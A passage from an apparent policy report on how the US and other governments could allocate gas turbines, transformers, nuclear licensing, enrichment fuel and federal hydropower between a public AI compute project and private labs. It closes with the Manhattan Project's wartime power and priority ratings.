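A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades that turn a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine, which adds about half as much electricity again from the same fuel. The exhaust in the largest models is hot enough to melt the first rows of blades, so those blades need internal cooling and ceramic coatings. Many are single crystals of nickel alloy, which few foundries can cast, and jet engine makers want the same castings.

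GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan dominate the market for large turbines. Mark Nelson of the consultancy Radiant Energy Group told Fortune that only a few companies in the world can make the most efficient ones.

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity using copper windings around a steel core. Large ones can weigh several hundred tons. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which wastes less energy than ordinary steel. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that makes it in the United States. Skilled workers do much of the winding by hand, usually to one customer's design, so a new factory takes years to reach full output.

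Turbine makers also fear building too many factories. Around 2000, US developers ordered far more turbines than they ended up needing, and orders then collapsed. Overcapacity was the main concern for most of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). As late as October 2025, GE Vernova saw no case for making more than 20 GW of turbines a year, as Utility Dive reported. The company now plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, mostly by adding machines to existing factories.

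### Backlogs, delivery dates and prices

GE Vernova had 116 GW of turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier. It shipped only 3 GW in that quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). By late October, it expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

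| Maker | Turbines under contract, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Delivery dates on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW targeted from late 2026 | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15 to 16 GW | 2029 and 2030 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 32 to 35 GW, large turbines only | Not given | Four to five years ahead |

Jaffe (2026), who writes about energy for the training company EUCI, reports the Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi backlogs. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) gives the Siemens Energy delivery dates and reports that the company expects worldwide gas turbine additions of 110 to 120 GW a year.

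Utility Dive's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas analyst Moses Sutton estimated GE Vernova's prices at about $790 per kilowatt for heavy-duty turbines and $950 for its most efficient combined-cycle models. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50 percent higher than in 2025. These prices cover only the equipment, and a finished power plant costs much more.

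Manufacturers publish less about transformers than about gas turbines. Siemens Energy's grid division, which makes transformers and other equipment, had €51 billion of unfilled orders at the end of June, according to Utility Dive. GE Vernova's equivalent division had more than $40 billion and booked about $800 million of US transformer orders in the second quarter. A large transformer typically costs several million dollars and takes two to four years to arrive.

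### Reserving a slot

A buyer usually pays a fee to reserve a slot in the factory's production schedule, then arranges a site, permits and financing before placing a firm order. At Siemens Energy, reservations become firm orders within 6 to 12 months. The company's *Earnings Release Q4 FY 2025* lists reservation fees among the customer payments that sharply raised its gas division's cash flow.

GE Vernova's 116 GW consisted of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations. The reservations are easier for a government to claim, because the buyers have committed less and may not have a site yet. Some will probably give up their slots anyway.

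Data centers account for less of the turbine backlog than the publicity suggests. In May 2025, about a third of GE Vernova's reserved capacity was linked to them, according to Axios. In July 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said about 20 percent of its customers were data centers and 80 percent were traditional buyers such as utilities. That split understates data centers' role, since many utilities are buying turbines to serve them. A government therefore could not easily tell from the order book which turbines would power a frontier lab.

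### Which governments control the factories

| Maker | Main sites for large turbines | Government with authority there |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Greenville, South Carolina | United States |
| GE Vernova | Belfort | France |
| Siemens Energy | Berlin | Germany |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Takasago | Japan |
| Doosan Enerbility | Changwon | South Korea |

Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have turbine plants in North Carolina and Georgia, which are subject to US law regardless of who owns them. GE Vernova is splitting its new capacity between South Carolina and France, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. ServerNews reported that Doosan, a newer competitor, has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US turbine orders, so a growing share of US supply comes from outside the three established makers.

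The United States has more influence over turbine parts than this table suggests. Two American companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, are among the main suppliers of turbine castings, and Howmet also sells to the German and Japanese manufacturers. The US government could slow foreign production by holding back castings, but that would also leave fewer turbines for American utilities.

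It has much less control over transformers, since the country imports most of its large units. South Korea, Mexico and several European countries are major suppliers.

### Four ways to allocate turbines and transformers

Priority-rated orders under the Defense Production Act are the strongest tool for machines made in the United States, and they could cover turbines as well as transformers. The president cannot issue binding orders to factories abroad, such as those in Berlin and Takasago, Japan. The Pentagon has arrangements with Japan, South Korea and other allies that let it ask foreign companies to put defense orders first, but these arrangements are voluntary.

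The European Union has a weaker version of the same power. Since May 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask companies to accept priority orders for essential goods during a declared emergency in the single market. Companies can refuse, and a wish to catch up in AI would be hard to present as that kind of emergency. A European public project would have to rely mainly on the French and German governments.

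GE Vernova has customers in 26 countries, so a ban on exporting American-made turbines could free some production slots, but US labs could buy them too unless the government also controlled domestic sales. Export limits could deny turbines to private AI campuses abroad only if Germany, Japan and South Korea joined in, and those countries could respond by restricting the transformers that the United States needs. Governments in the Middle East are already buying more power equipment because of the Iran war, according to Euronext, and would have good reason to turn to other suppliers.

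Bulk purchase is the only one of these tools that works equally well at home and abroad, because the government acts only as a customer. But it would have to accept late delivery. GE Vernova expected to have sold more than half of its 2031 slots by the end of 2026. To get equipment sooner, a government could pay existing holders for their earlier slots, if the manufacturer agreed to the transfer.

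A government could also try to deny turbines to the labs by buying them all. At Sutton's price of $950 per kilowatt, GE Vernova's planned output for 2028 would cost about $23 billion. That is more than four times the federal commitment to the Genesis Mission, and other manufacturers could still supply the labs. Utilities would also lose turbines they need to maintain the electricity supply.

A national reserve suits transformers better than turbines. DOE studied a transformer reserve after Congress asked for a plan in 2015, but preferred to let the industry share spares. Since utilities order transformers for particular voltages and sites, a reserve would need many types or a few flexible designs. Starting one now would worsen the shortage at first, because the government would be storing transformers that other buyers could use immediately. The April 2026 determinations under the DPA allow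 DOE to help pay for new factories, which would take longer but would add to supply.

### Turbines for a 5 GW public campus

A public project that powered a 5 GW campus entirely with gas would need slots for ten 7HA.03 turbines, GE Vernova's largest model for the US grid. Each produces about 430 MW alone and about 640 MW with a steam turbine. Eight combined-cycle units would supply 5.1 GW, and two more would cover maintenance and breakdowns.

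The project could save construction time by leaving out the steam turbines. It would then need twelve gas turbines and two spares, and would burn roughly 50% more gas per unit of electricity. The table assumes GE Vernova's output figures cover only the gas turbines.

| GE Vernova's yearly output | Ten turbines, 4.3 GW | Fourteen turbines, 6 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GW, the rate of shipments in spring 2026 | 36% | 50% |
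| 20 GW, the target for late 2026 | 22% | 30% |
| 24 GW, the target for 2028 | 18% | 25% |
| 30 GW, the target for 2030 | 14% | 20% |

One campus would therefore take about a fifth of the company's 2028 output and just under 4 percent of the worldwide market that Siemens Energy expects. The campus's ten turbines would equal two-thirds of the 15 that GE Vernova sold in its most efficient class in the second quarter of 2026.

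If DOE used rated orders to put these ten turbines first in 2028, each later customer would wait about two months longer. They would wait a little over four months longer if only half the output came from US factories and those factories had to fill the whole order. Only about one in five of the delayed customers would be a data center.

The campus would also need transformers. If each could carry 500 MW, the power plant would need at least ten to raise the voltage and the campus at least ten to lower it, plus spares. DOE would have to secure these separately from the turbines, and one late delivery could leave a finished turbine unable to supply the campus.

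### Executive Order 14421

On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the high-voltage grid. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), covers large transformers, turbines, generators, batteries and inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid. It revives and widens an order from Trump's first term, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

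The order bans foreign equipment only if DOE finds that the purchase involves a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses an undue risk, such as sabotage or a sudden loss of supply. The term covers countries under a US arms embargo and others that DOE judges harmful to national security. The supply chain company Exiger expects DOE to start with China, Iran, Russia and North Korea (Exiger's *EO 14421*). Turbines from Germany, Japan and South Korea should therefore remain available, unless DOE objects to a Chinese part inside them.

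DOE had until December 24 to publish its rules, so the effect on supply is still uncertain. It will probably be greatest for batteries, inverters and some transformers. The US grid depends heavily on foreign equipment, much of it Chinese, according to POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026). DOE can also order utilities to replace installed equipment. If it did so widely, utilities and new data centers would compete for the same supply.

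The shortage would affect the public project too, possibly more severely. The order directs DOE to recommend, by February 2027, changes to federal purchasing rules that would favor energy equipment made in the United States. If those changes took effect, a government-run project might have to wait for an American transformer while a private lab bought one from South Korea.

DOE could offset this through the order's licenses and its list of approved suppliers. It could, for example, license a Chinese battery system for the public campus and refuse the same system to a lab. That would be hard to defend on security grounds, since sabotage at the government's own AI site would do at least as much harm. A private campus with no grid connection might fall outside the order, which applies to equipment in the interconnected grid and the power stations that support it.

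### What a lab can use instead

Some data centers already run on their own gas plants, many of which use smaller machines than the ones in shortest supply. The waits below are approximate and lengthen as orders increase.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Typical wait | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small industrial turbines | 5 to 60 MW | 1 to 3 years | Burn more fuel than a combined-cycle plant |
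| Aircraft-derived turbines | 30 to 115 MW | 1.5 to 3 years | High price |
| Piston engines | 2 to 20 MW | 1 to 2 years | Many units to maintain |
| Fuel cells | Under 1 MW, installed in groups | Several months to a year | High price; stacks wear out |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | 1 to 2 years to build | Very large area; needs backup |
| Refurbished turbines | Varies | Several months to 2 years | Limited number available |

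Turbines based on jet engines are the closest substitute. They start within minutes and arrive largely assembled. Sutton put GE Vernova's price at about $1,800 per kilowatt, about $1,000 more than for a heavy-duty turbine. A lab would pay roughly $1 billion extra for a 1 GW campus. Leaving that campus's chips idle for a year would waste about $4.8 billion, so a lab could justify the higher price if it saved even three months.

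Demand for substitutes is creating new backlogs. GE Vernova sold 61 aircraft-derived turbines in the second quarter of 2026, while a 5 GW campus would need about 100 of them at 50 MW each, not counting spares. Baker Hughes, which makes smaller turbines, reported record orders that summer, partly for power generation.

Fuel cells generate electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They need no turbine castings, and a developer can add them in stages. A developer can also add piston engines in stages, but a 1 GW campus would need at least 50 of the largest ones. Refurbishers can move a used turbine from a closed power plant or rebuild a retired aircraft engine as a generator. ProEnergy, a company in Missouri, makes 48 MW units from engines that once powered Boeing 747s.

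Solar power avoids gas equipment but takes far more land. In the sunny Southwest, panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a steady 1 GW would need more than 4 GW of panels and about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover the night. The panels alone could occupy around 25,000 acres, more than nine times the private land at Portsmouth. The lab would still need backup generators for long cloudy periods, though it would use them much less. Solar is also the substitute most exposed to Executive Order 14421, because China dominates battery production and makes many of the inverters.

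A government could extend priority orders to engines and small turbines as well, but it would have to deal with dozens of manufacturers in many countries instead of three or four. Hospitals, factories and oil fields also use these machines. Taking enough of them to stop the labs would require controls over much of the market for industrial power equipment.

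## Government leverage over nuclear power

The US government has more chances to refuse nuclear power than any other way of powering a data center. A lab that cannot get a gas turbine can buy engines from dozens of manufacturers, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may build or operate a commercial reactor without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency whose members the president appoints. The Department of Energy (DOE) also controls part of the fuel supply and is responsible for the spent fuel. But most of these powers exist for safety, and new reactors take so long to build that favoring one project would have little effect before the 2030s.

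### From design approval to spent fuel

A developer can ask the NRC to certify a reactor design in advance, or submit it as part of the application for a single project. Many developers of small reactors seek a construction permit first and an operating license later. A combined license covers both stages but requires a more complete design at the start.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, applied in May 2025 to build a 300 MW reactor at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff reviewed the reactor's safety, the commission held a public hearing, and TVA received its construction permit in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). TVA has not set a date for construction and is still negotiating with partners over who will pay for it. It also needs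 an operating license before it can start the reactor.

The Price-Anderson Act requires the owner of a large reactor to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor operators share the cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. DOE indemnifies its own nuclear contractors, so a company running a reactor for a public AI project might not have to buy this insurance.

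Before the NRC can issue an operating license, the developer must have a contract with DOE for disposing of the spent fuel, or be negotiating one in good faith. DOE could try to delay a lab's reactor by refusing to sign. Under its existing contracts, DOE was supposed to start collecting spent fuel in 1998. It never did, and taxpayers have paid reactor owners more than $10 billion in damages.

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that states can refuse new nuclear plants for economic reasons, although only the federal government can regulate radiation safety. A president therefore could not guarantee a public project a reactor in a state that opposed it, at least on private land.

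The government would struggle to use NRC licensing to hold back the labs. The commission has to consider safety and "the common defense and security", but in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) a federal appeals court read that phrase narrowly, connecting it to matters such as protecting secrets and keeping nuclear material from enemies. The Atomic Energy Act also leaves the sale of a reactor's electricity to the regulators who oversee other power plants. If the NRC rejected a safe reactor because a private lab would buy its output, the developer would have a good case in court. A president could still slow a project by influencing the commission. Trump fired one of its members in June 2025.

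### The 18-month deadline

In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to decide on new reactors and a year to decide on the continued operation of existing ones. The NRC finished the Clinch River review in 14 months. In November 2026 it approved Long Mott, a plant of four 80 MW reactors that the chemical company Dow may build in Texas. The NRC also met its 18-month schedule for that review, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Long Mott's construction permit was the year's third for an advanced reactor, according to the NRC's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

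The government-owned applicant got its permit faster, but the two reactor designs differ too much for this to be evidence of favoritism. Clinch River would use a water-cooled reactor based on a design the NRC already knew. Before Long Mott, the NRC had never approved a reactor with a core of fuel pebbles.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, according to Patel (2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Like the deadlines, faster licensing would help private developers as much as a public project.

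A permit also doesn't require its holder to build. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and if it goes ahead, the plant would start up early in the next decade. At Vogtle in Georgia, the most recent large US nuclear project, the NRC took almost four years to license two reactors, and the owners then took more than eleven years to bring the first into service.

### Reactors that DOE or the military can authorize

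The NRC does not license most reactors that DOE or the armed forces build for their own use. DOE reviews the safety of its reactors itself, and the military can approve its own under a separate part of the Atomic Energy Act.

Executive Order 14301, also from May 2025, directed DOE to use this authority for private developers' test reactors and to have three of them reach criticality by July 4, 2026. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Deployable Energy's Unity reactor was the third to reach criticality. In another announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) said that a fourth reactor, from Aalo Atomics, had followed before the deadline.

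These reactors are a long way from powering a data center. Antares, the first company to succeed, reached criticality at essentially zero power. "This is not electricity generation," wrote John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory (quoted in Patel, 2026, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). The military's first reactors will also be small. Radiant plans to deliver one to Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado in 2028, but its design produces about 1 MW, so a 1 GW campus would need about a thousand of them.

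A 1974 law limits which reactors DOE can run without an NRC license. The NRC must license a DOE demonstration reactor that supplies a utility's grid or is meant to show that a design is ready for commercial use. A reactor that DOE ran only to power its own AI campus might avoid NRC licensing, which an AI lab's reactor on private land would need. This may be a public project's clearest legal advantage in nuclear power. To keep it, the project would have to give up selling surplus electricity to the grid, and it would need another source of power whenever the reactor shut down.

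Private developers will share some of the benefit. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalized a rule that lets them cite a Department of Energy (DOE) or military authorization when they apply for a commercial license. The order behind the rule calls for the NRC to focus on risks that the earlier review did not cover, according to the agency's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*. Applicants must still meet all NRC requirements and explain any differences in design or site, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A company could test its reactor with DOE and then sell the same design to a frontier lab.

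### Who gets the scarce fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges called a cascade. Existing US power reactors use fuel with up to 5 percent uranium-235. Most advanced designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent.

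American suppliers do not yet sell HALEU commercially, so DOE set up a program in 2020 to provide it from government sources. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) lists the recipients:

- April 2025: TRISO-X, Kairos Power, Radiant, Westinghouse and TerraPower
- August 2025: Antares, Standard Nuclear, and Abilene Christian University with Natura Resources
- July 2026: NASA, for a spacecraft bound for Mars, and Radiant, for its Air Force reactor

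DOE has already favored some reactor projects over others when allocating fuel, and its latest round of allocations went entirely to government missions. It could give a public AI project priority in the same way. However, Executive Order 14299 directed DOE to set aside at least 20 metric tons of HALEU for private projects that would power AI and other infrastructure at DOE sites.

The 20-ton reserve of this fuel could supply 1 GW of electricity from reactors like Long Mott's for less than four years, not counting the fuel needed to start them. Each of Long Mott's four reactors would produce 200 MW of heat and 80 MW of electricity, so 1 GW of electricity would require 2,500 MW of heat. Their designer, X-energy, expects to get about 165 gigawatt-days of heat from each metric ton of uranium, so producing 2,500 MW all year would take about 5.5 tons.

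Centrus Energy operates the only US cascade that makes HALEU, according to Patel (2026), in *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract*. It produced about 900 kilograms in a year during the second phase of its HALEU contract with DOE, completed in mid-2025. At that rate, Centrus would need about six years to make one year's fuel for that gigawatt. DOE is paying Centrus to expand through a $900 million contract and has promised the same amount to General Matter, a newer company that plans to enrich uranium at Paducah.

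Centrus intends to run its cascade commercially, and private buyers are already signing up:

- Oklo wants fuel for up to five reactors, with deliveries from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026).
- X-energy has hired Centrus to enrich its fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *X-Energy and Centrus sign HALEU supply agreement* (2026).
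- Antares expects deliveries to begin by the end of the decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026).

As these contracts take effect, DOE will have less control over who gets HALEU. It will keep some influence as the company's landlord and largest backer, and could use the Defense Production Act to put its own fuel order first. But a lab could avoid the HALEU shortage by choosing a reactor that runs on ordinary fuel, such as the one at Clinch River.

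### TVA and federal hydropower

The government also sells electricity through the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). TVA supplies about ten million people in seven southeastern states, mostly through local utilities, and runs seven reactors with a combined capacity of about 8 GW. The president appoints its board members and can remove them. In 2025 Trump removed so many that the board could not approve major decisions for months.

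TVA's board must approve new loads above 100 MW, and in November 2024 it approved 150 MW for xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. The board could refuse such requests and supply a public project instead. TVA sells directly to some federal facilities, including Oak Ridge, so it would not need a local utility's cooperation. A campus on the spare federal land at Oak Ridge could use about 735 MW, and the planned Clinch River reactor could supply about 40% of that.

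TVA would have trouble providing much more. It funds itself through electricity sales, and Congress has capped its debt at $30 billion. Its interim chief executive, Mike Skaggs, has said that local customers should not bear the cost of a first-of-its-kind reactor. If TVA gave a public campus 1 GW from its existing plants, it would have to replace that power or cut supply to other customers. A company can also avoid waiting for TVA by running gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis.

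Four other federal agencies, called power marketing administrations, sell electricity from government dams. The largest are Bonneville in the Northwest and the Western Area Power Administration, which covers much of the West. Laws including the Reclamation Project Act of 1939 and the Flood Control Act of 1944 require them to give preference to public bodies and cooperatives, so a town's utility can buy this cheap power ahead of a private company.

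A public AI project run by DOE would probably qualify as a preference customer in the West, because the Western Area Power Administration gives federal agencies that status and already supplies DOE laboratories in California. A new government corporation might qualify as a public body, depending on the region's rules. An intergovernmental project would have a weaker claim, and a private company with a government contract would probably have none.

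Preference does not entitle a newcomer to power that others have already bought. Western's contracts for power from dams in central California run until the end of 2054, and Bonneville has signed contracts with its utilities through 2044. When Congress renewed the allocation of power from Hoover Dam in 2011, it reserved 5 percent, or about 100 MW of capacity, for new customers. A 1 GW campus would use more than twice the electricity the whole dam generates in a typical year.

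Bonneville also charges a higher rate, instead of its cheapest one, when a facility adds 10 MW or more of average demand within a year. This rule covers federal agencies, and a 1 GW campus would be 100 times the threshold.

### What the technology companies have bought

Technology companies have made three kinds of nuclear deal: contracts for power from running reactors, support for restarting closed ones, and orders for new designs. The table includes Palisades for comparison, although its buyers are rural electricity cooperatives.

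| Plant or developer | Buyer | Size | Agreed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon | 1,920 MW | June 2025 | Running |
| Clinton, Illinois | Meta | 1,121 MW | June 2025 | Running; contract starts in 2027 |
| Vistra plants, Ohio and Pennsylvania | Meta | 2,609 MW | January 2026 | 2,176 MW running; the rest from later upgrades |
| Three Mile Island unit 1, Pennsylvania | Microsoft | 835 MW | September 2024 | Restart planned for 2027 |
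| Palisades, Michigan | Cooperatives | 805 MW | 2023 | Fuel loaded; not yet generating |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google | 615 MW | October 2025 | Restart planned for 2029 |
| Kairos Power | Google | 500 MW | October 2024 | First 50 MW planned for 2030 |
| X-energy, Washington State | Amazon | Up to 960 MW | October 2024 | Planned for the 2030s |
| Oklo, Ohio | Meta | 1,200 MW | January 2026 | First reactors planned for 2030 |
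| TerraPower | Meta | Up to 2,800 MW | January 2026 | First reactors planned for 2032 |

The three restarts total about 2.25 GW, as Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* reports. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began, according to The Express' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026).

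Palisades is the furthest along, but its owner, Holtec, stopped loading fuel in September after one assembly tilted. Holtec had a special machine built to retrieve it, and all 204 assemblies were in place by November 30, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The company still has to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurize the cooling water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

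Three Mile Island shows how much a restart depends on federal decisions. In June 2026, FERC let Constellation, the plant's owner, transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights from another plant (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). In September, the NRC and DOE found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation hopes to generate power before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026).

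DOE has also lent $1 billion for Three Mile Island and guaranteed a loan of up to $1.52 billion for Palisades. It could have asked for a share of the electricity in return, but the output of both plants was already sold. So far, the government has used its influence over nuclear power to help private buyers.

### DOE's nuclear campuses

The Department of Energy (DOE) may get another chance to bargain through its Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. These would bring together work such as enriching uranium, making fuel, and recycling or disposing of spent fuel, and could also include reactors and data centers. In July 2026 DOE chose Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho from 28 applications, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026).

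In December the Department of Energy began drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, according to *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026). Idaho was not selected but is still negotiating, according to *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus* (Mullenix, 2026). Oklahoma has not yet chosen a site, according to *Oklahoma Moves Closer to Hosting $50 Billion Nuclear Campus* (Focal News, 2026).

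Because the host agreements are still drafts, DOE could ask for a site and a share of any reactor's output for a public AI project. Many of the states applied for the jobs and investment, but they would have bargaining power too, since DOE needs somewhere to put spent fuel. Any new reactors in these states would probably come online too late to affect the AI race this decade.

### How much new reactors could supply by 2030

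If TerraPower's first plant in Wyoming (345 MW), Oklo's first reactor in Idaho (75 MW) and Kairos's first power plant in Tennessee (50 MW) all started by the end of 2030, they would together supply 470 MW, about a fifth of the power Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus to need in 2028.

DOE's forecast for 2028 implies that US data centers will use 37 to 66 GW on average. The 470 MW from the new reactors would be about 1 percent of that. If AI accounted for half of data center demand, the new reactors would meet only about 2 percent of AI's demand, even if all their electricity went to AI. The three restarts could supply another 3 to 6 percent of total data center demand, but their electricity already has buyers.

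Blocking every new reactor would therefore barely affect the labs before 2030. Giving a public project all 470 MW would help it more, but the project would still need far more power to match the largest private campuses. Nuclear licensing could matter more in the 2030s if the designs work and companies can build the reactors in large numbers.

### Could the government block power from running reactors?

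The 94 reactors already operating in the United States have a capacity of about 97 GW, so control over them would matter much more. But the NRC has little power over where their electricity goes. It can suspend a license for safety reasons, and owners need its approval to extend one. It could not easily shut a reactor by delaying an extension, because the old license stays in force while the NRC considers an application filed on time.

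Shutting down a reactor would be a poor way to hold back a lab, because a data center on the grid would keep running on power from other plants while the whole region ran short of electricity.

In November 2024, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected a plan to send more power directly from Susquehanna, an operating nuclear plant, to an Amazon data center beside it. Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, responded with a larger contract that delivers the power through the grid.

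If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC suspend licenses, take back nuclear fuel or order a plant to operate when it finds this necessary for defense. The government must pay for any damage caused by taking fuel or operating a plant. A president cannot activate these powers alone, and they do not expressly let the NRC choose who receives the electricity.

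The French government has more direct control because it owns EDF, which runs all 57 of the country's power reactors. In 2024 France exported about 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, an average of about 10 GW, so the country could power a large public campus without waiting for a new reactor. In February 2025 EDF offered data center developers four of its sites, with 2 GW of grid connections. The government could reserve such sites for a public project, but EU competition and state aid rules would make it harder to refuse private labs electricity or to sell the project electricity below the market price.

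## How the United States powered its uranium enrichment plants

The US government's uranium enrichment plants are the only American case of a state project using electricity on a national scale. Unlike France today, the government could not rely on existing power stations. It took scarce equipment ahead of other buyers, but it got most of the electricity by adding new power stations.

### Oak Ridge and Hanford

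The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, mainly in two plants. Y-12 used huge electromagnets to separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium. K-25 pumped uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers.

Planners wanted a site between the Alleghenies and the Rockies with 100 to 150 MW of electricity and 370,000 gallons of water a minute. They also considered sites near Chicago, near Shasta Dam in California and in Washington State. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the atomic bomb project, wrote in its official history of Oak Ridge that electricity was the main reason for choosing Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority already had a high-voltage line across part of the land, so it had to build only a few miles of new line to reach the first substation.

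The planners had underestimated how much power they would need. Oak Ridge's load peaked at 298 MW in August 1945, and earlier that year they had expected it to reach 455 MW by January 1946.

K-25 also needed electricity at variable frequencies, so the Army built a coal-fired power station beside it. The station's 14 generators could produce 238 MW, compared with 132 MW at TVA's nearby Norris Dam, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. Workers started building the first boiler in October 1943, and the first turbine was running by mid-April 1944. Surplus power could be sent to TVA for a credit on the Army's bill.

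Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in reactors instead of enriching uranium. It used water from the Columbia River and electricity from the Bonneville Power Administration. Even a short interruption could have been disastrous, so in September 1944 the War Production Board, which controlled wartime industry, ordered Bonneville to supply Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, "regardless of contractual obligations." A public AI project might want the same protection in a shortage. But Bonneville never had to use the order, according to the Manhattan District's history of the priorities program (1947).

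### How the project got the top priority rating

In July 1942 the project received a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. The rating helped hide the project's importance but was often too low to get equipment on time. In early 1943, for example, the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already had the higher AA-1 rating.

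General Leslie Groves, who led the project, had asked for a way around this problem. On September 26, 1942, the project gained the authority to give AAA, the highest rating, to any item it could not otherwise get in time. The War Production Board usually wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating, but the project could not provide one without revealing secrets. The board agreed to let the project's liaison officer in Washington approve the ratings alone and report each one within 24 hours, an authority no other program had.

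The AAA rating applied to individual orders, while the project's overall rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944. By March 1946 the project had used AAA ratings for more than $77 million of orders, or about 4 percent of its total cost of roughly $2 billion. Even so, it accounted for 41 percent of all AAA orders by value between October 1944 and February 1945, compared with 23 percent for the rest of the Army.

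The War Production Board could also order a factory to change its production schedule. The Manhattan District said it benefited more than anyone else from these orders. About 1,200 of them went to steel mills and foundries.

### What other users gave up

Other war programs lost factory time and workers to the District. For about a year it scheduled almost all the output of Thordarson Electric, a Chicago company that made transformers and electrical filters. It reserved about 95 percent of the Duriron Company's capacity for machining alloy steel, which producers of aviation fuel, ammunition chemicals and tire cord also needed. The War Production Board ordered Allis-Chalmers to move a total of about 300 machinists from its main factory to one making blowers for K-25. The board and the Army's supply staff repeatedly complained that the District's last-minute orders were delaying other programs.

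The District also tried to limit disruption to other war production. Buying enough copper for Y-12's magnets would have disrupted artillery shell production, so the District borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. It obtained about 4,000 used machine tools along with 5,000 new ones.

The project's high priority did not automatically protect its suppliers. During a natural gas shortage in the winter of 1944–45, the War Production Board ranked factories to decide which would lose their gas first. The District found that several of its essential suppliers were ranked too low because secrecy had hidden their connection to the project. A public AI campus with guaranteed electricity could have the same problem if a power shortage stopped the factories that make its equipment.

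There is much less evidence that other customers lost electricity. According to Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, TVA's capacity grew from 1,493 MW in November 1942 to 2,507 MW in August 1945, an increase of more than three times the 310 MW that Oak Ridge's power connections could deliver. TVA built Douglas Dam in just over 12 months and Cherokee Dam in 16. Aluminum producers, TVA's other critical wartime customers, also needed the new supply, so Oak Ridge used power that others could have used. But TVA could supply Oak Ridge without cutting off existing customers.

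### Paducah, Portsmouth and the utility consortia

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the nuclear program in 1947. In the early 1950s it built two more enrichment plants, at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. Both used gaseous diffusion, as K-25 had, and needed far more electricity than wartime Oak Ridge had used.

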